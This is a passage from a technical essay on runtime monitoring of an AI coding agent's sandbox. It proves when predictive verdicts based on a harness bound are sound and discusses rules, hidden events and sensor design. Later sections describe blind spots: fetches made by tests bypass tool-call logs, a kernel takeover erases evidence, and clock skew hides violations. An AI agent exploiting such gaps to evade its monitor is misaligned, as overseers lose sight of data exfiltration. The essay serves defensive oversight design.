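Both firm verdicts are correct whenever *T* ⊆ *B*. Let *w* be the complete run the agent is in the middle of. It belongs to *T* and therefore to *B*, and it begins with *u*, so *w* is in *B*(*u*). If the verdict is "satisfied", then *B*(*u*) ⊆ *P*, so *w* obeys the rule. If the verdict is "violated", then *B*(*u*) and *P* have no run in common, so *w* breaks the rule. The monitor never reports "outside the bound", because *B*(*u*) contains *w*.

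Like the proof of the bound itself, this proof assumes nothing about the model. If *every* trace in *B*(*u*) is bad, the real agent's trace must be bad, whereas a single bad trace in *B* is no evidence about the real agent.

### The coding agent's verdicts

The bound for the new harness has two states. In the "open" state, the agent may read, write and fetch, and starting the tests moves the bound to "closed". In the "closed" state, the agent may read, write and test, and the bound never returns to "open".

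| Trace so far | Verdict without a bound | Verdict with *B* | Verdict with an imprecise bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| read | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| read, fetch | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| read, test | Unknown | Satisfied | Unknown |
| test | Unknown | Satisfied | Unknown |

After "read, test", no run in *B* contains another fetch, so every run in *B*(*u*) obeys the rule. In the last row, the rule is safe once the tests have started, even though the agent may not have opened the customer file yet.

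The last column shows what happens if the analyser handles `network_open` as it handled other variables in the loop. The variable is true on entry to the first round and may be false on entry to later ones. The analyser joins these values into "true or false" and loses the connection between the variable and the tests. It must then treat a fetch as possible in any round, so the imprecise bound contains "read, test, fetch" and the verdict goes back to "unknown". This bound is still sound, so any firm verdict based on it would be correct. In general, loosening a sound bound can change a firm verdict only to "unknown". To keep "satisfied", the analyser has to track the open and closed cases separately, which can double the number of states.

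The monitor can be a lookup table. The analyser combines the states of the bound with those of the rule's automaton, as in the check of workflow graphs, and works out for each pair whether the run can still obey the rule and whether it can still break it. During the run, the monitor looks up one entry per event. By Leucker's calculation, the table's size may grow exponentially with the size of the bound and doubly exponentially with the length of the rule, but the monitor can compute entries as it needs them instead of storing the whole table.

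*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks on a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear waste store. The rover's design description serves as *B*. On a normal mission, the monitor established that the rover would visit every inspection point, and did so eight events before this would otherwise have been explicit. After a high radiation reading, it established that the mission would fail, two events before the rover aborted. It could not establish any earlier whether a normal mission would succeed, because only the last event settles that.

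In artificial tests, the processing time per event rose from about 0.3 milliseconds for a description with 10 states to more than 700 milliseconds for one with 200 states, which also took about six and a half minutes to prepare. Ferrando and colleagues attribute this to their prototype, but it is still a reason to give the monitor only the parts of a harness's bound that affect the rule.

### Events the monitor can't see

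The customer file is in /work, so the tests can read it too. A monitor that records only tool calls can't detect such a hidden read, but its verdict after "test" is still "satisfied", because the bound rules out any later fetch whether or not the read happened.

In general, the monitor uses the set *O* of traces compatible with its record, and replaces *B*(*u*) with all the runs in *B* that begin with a trace in *O*. The same proof works, provided the actual trace is in *O*.

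Cimatti and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a simulated factory line that fills bottles in two stages. A fault that no sensor detects can leave a bottle without one of its ingredients. With a description of the line, the monitor reported a violation at step 6, while the bottle was still at the first position, but without one it could not do so until step 10, when the bottle reached the end.

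A monitor can directly record that the agent opened a file, but it may need a classifier that is sometimes wrong to decide whether a message contains customer data. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, 2026) combines separate monitors for location, history and the meaning of text. Their verdicts have four possible values, so that a component with uncertain output can't produce a definite refusal. The same caution applies here, because if a classifier decides which events enter the trace, its mistakes can remove the actual trace from *O*, and the proof then no longer applies.

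### Rules that require an action

Suppose the owner also requires the agent to run the tests before it finishes. A monitor can't use the bound to guarantee this, because an arbitrary chooser may never ask for the tests. The verdict therefore stays "unknown" until the tests start, even with a more precise analysis of the same harness.

The owner can fix this by having the harness run the tests itself when the loop ends. If the analyser can show that every run reaches this code, the monitor can give the verdict "satisfied" before the model produces any output. The step limit helps, but a request to the model's service might hang forever, so each call needs a time limit too. The owner also has to assume that the machine doesn't lose power.

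Ferrando and colleagues' monitor reports, after a high radiation reading, that a rover will abort its mission, because every continuation in the description of the rover ends that way. They repeatedly point out that this assumes the rover obeys the description. We could similarly assume that a language model will always test its changes, for instance after seeing it do so in a thousand logged runs. The monitor would then reach firm verdicts more often, but they would depend on the model's habits, and an update to the model could make them false.

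The monitor in *ProbGuard* (Poskitt and Sun, 2025) instead estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state, and intervenes when this falls below a threshold. This estimate can be informative where a bound gives only "unknown". But it depends on what the agent is likely to do, which a bound deliberately ignores, so it doesn't support the same proof as a bound.

Limits in the harness can also let the monitor report "violated" early. Suppose the harness allows only two tests, and a rule requires a test after every change to the program. If the agent changes the program after the second test, no run in *B* can still satisfy the rule. The monitor reports the violation at once instead of at the end, while the owner may still be able to grant an extra test.

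### Whether a verdict ever comes

A rule is usually defined as *monitorable* if every trace has some finite continuation that would produce a firm verdict. The standard name for a trace with no such continuation is an "ugly" prefix (Bollig, 2026, *Runtime Verification*), and after one the monitor reports "unknown" forever. *Monitorability Under Assumptions* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2020) extends the definition to monitors with an assumption such as *B*: every trace possible under the assumption must have such a continuation that is also possible under it.

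Assumptions can make a rule monitorable. Cimatti and colleagues generated monitors for 55 common patterns of rule, with and without the assumption that a certain condition begins to hold at most twice. The assumption made eight of the patterns monitorable. The rule about testing every change also depends on an assumption, because a limit on the number of tests lets the monitor report "violated" early.

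But monitorability is a weak guarantee. It requires only that *B* contain a continuation that would settle the verdict, and the real agent may never produce it. Suppose a coding agent has no step limit, and the rule is again that a test must follow every change. The rule is monitorable under *B* because *B* lets the run end at any moment, and the end would settle the verdict. But if the owner keeps the agent running as a permanent service, the run never ends. The monitor observes change, test, change, test, and after each of them *B* still contains runs in which some later change goes untested, so the verdict stays "unknown" for as long as the service runs.

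Henzinger and Saraç prove that a stronger assumption can make a monitorable rule unmonitorable. Their example is a rule requiring that an event *a* never happens and that, from some point on, only the event *c* happens. If *a* is possible, the rule is monitorable, because one occurrence of *a* would refute it. If a stronger assumption excludes *a*, no finite trace can settle the second requirement. The reachable behaviour *T* can differ from *B* in the same way, because *B* may include an event that would settle the verdict but that the real agent can't produce.

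*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) objects that the usual definition of monitorability makes verdicts possible "without guarantees to actually reach them". Its own definition guarantees that a monitor detects either all the bad behaviours or all the good ones. An owner who wants an alarm needs the monitor to detect all the bad ones, and for many rules it can. A *safety property* is a rule whose every violation is certain after some finite trace. The rule about the customer file is a safety property, because a fetch after a read breaks it whatever happens next. Henzinger and Saraç show that a safety property remains one under every stronger assumption, so the monitor will catch every breach of this rule whatever subset of *B* the real agent produces.

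There is no such guarantee for "satisfied". A model that opens the customer file and then only edits code leaves the verdict at "unknown" until the run ends. A step limit and a time limit on each step ensure that the run ends. Once it has ended, if the monitor has seen every relevant event, *B*(*u*) contains only one complete run, the one that continues with "ended" forever, so the verdict must be firm.

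### When the trace leaves the bound

Now suppose that `disconnect_container` fails without reporting an error. The agent starts the tests, and the monitor reports "satisfied". Then the monitor observes a fetch. No run in *B* begins with "test, fetch", so *B*(*u*) is empty.

Leucker's definition has no separate case for an empty set of runs. Because the set is empty, it is true that all its runs obey the rule and also that all of them break it, so the conditions for both firm verdicts are met. A program that checks for "satisfied" first would keep reporting "satisfied" when the bound has failed. Cimatti and colleagues describe the output in this case as undefined, so they added a fourth verdict. Ferrando and colleagues check each event against the description before making any prediction.

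Leaving the bound is different from breaking the rule, as Ferrando and colleagues emphasise. An ordinary monitor, which doesn't use *B*, shows the difference if it runs alongside:

| Trace | Verdict with *B* before the fetch | Verdict with *B* after the fetch | Ordinary verdict after the fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| test, fetch | Satisfied | Outside the bound | Unknown |
| read, test, fetch | Satisfied | Outside the bound | Violated |

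After "test, fetch", nothing bad has happened yet, because nobody has read the customer file. The sequence "read, test, fetch" does break the rule, but a monitor that reported only "outside the bound" would not show this.

In both cases, the earlier "satisfied" was unfounded when the monitor issued it, although nothing in the trace showed this at the time. The proof relied on the complete run *w* being in *B*, and the fetch shows that it never was. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a firm verdict can never change to the opposite firm verdict as the trace grows, but it can change to "out-of-model", which is then permanent. A verdict that the ordinary monitor had also reached is still valid, because it never depended on *B*.

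The monitor should report the event that fell outside the bound *B*, the earlier verdicts that relied on *B*, and the ordinary verdict on the trace so far. The harness should then stop the run. One event outside *B* also refutes the bound for every other run with the same software and settings, including runs that stayed within *B* and that the monitor reported as "satisfied". Before relying on any of those verdicts again, the owner needs to find out whether the cause was a wrong setting, a flaw in the enforcing software or a mistake in the analyser.

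The monitor's alarm can come too late, because the first connection outside *B* may have carried the customer records away before the monitor detects it. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of check for software that controls physical machines, and the distinction also applies here. A check on the controller's choices can replace an unsafe action before it takes effect, but a check on whether the machine still matches its description has to wait for measurements of what happened.

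### Why the sensor should be independent

The monitor can draw these conclusions only if a sensor records the events. If the monitor reads the harness's own log and the container is still connected, a test can contact the mirror directly, and the log will have no entry for the fetch because it was not a tool call. The actual trace is "read, test, fetch", but the log records "read, test", and the monitor reports "satisfied". The log is accurate about tool calls and is incomplete only if the sandbox has failed, but that is when the owner needs it.

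Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, found a related problem in software whose proof depends on assumptions about its surroundings. Programmers typically build the monitor into the program's code. But the program receives its input through a library that may change the format first, so the researchers needed an additional proof that an alarm means an assumption was actually breached.

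Recording system calls brings the sensor closer to the effects. *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (2018) explains that researchers like these records because they come straight from the kernel, without intermediate processing that could obscure events. A kernel sensor would detect the test's connection even if the harness and Docker had both failed. But the same kernel enforces the container's network rules, so an agent that exploits a flaw to take over the kernel can remove both the restriction and the evidence.

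The owner can put the sensor for network connections on another machine. The mirror's log would show the forbidden fetch, and a router that records all the container's traffic would also show connections to other addresses. These records don't depend on the machine that runs the sandbox, but they don't show when the agent read the customer file, so the monitor must merge them with the harness's records.

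Merging records from machines with different clocks can leave the order of events uncertain. Suppose the harness records the start of the tests at 12:00:02, the mirror records a fetch at 12:00:03, and the clocks may differ by up to two seconds. The set *O* then contains both "test, fetch" and "fetch, test". *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) shows that assumptions can make verdicts more precise even when the input is imprecise. Assuming the bound *B* is dangerous here, because the monitor could dismiss evidence that *B* is false. Only "fetch, test" is possible under *B*, so the monitor discards "test, fetch" and reports "satisfied", even though the discarded order, if it occurred, would violate *B*.

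The harness can prevent this by waiting more than four seconds after the last fetch before it starts the tests. Even with the largest clock error, the mirror then records every legitimate fetch more than two seconds before the harness records the start of the tests. A fetch made after the tests start can't get a timestamp that early. If the analyser includes the delay in *B*, the monitor can therefore recognise every fetch in the mirror's log that breaks the bound.
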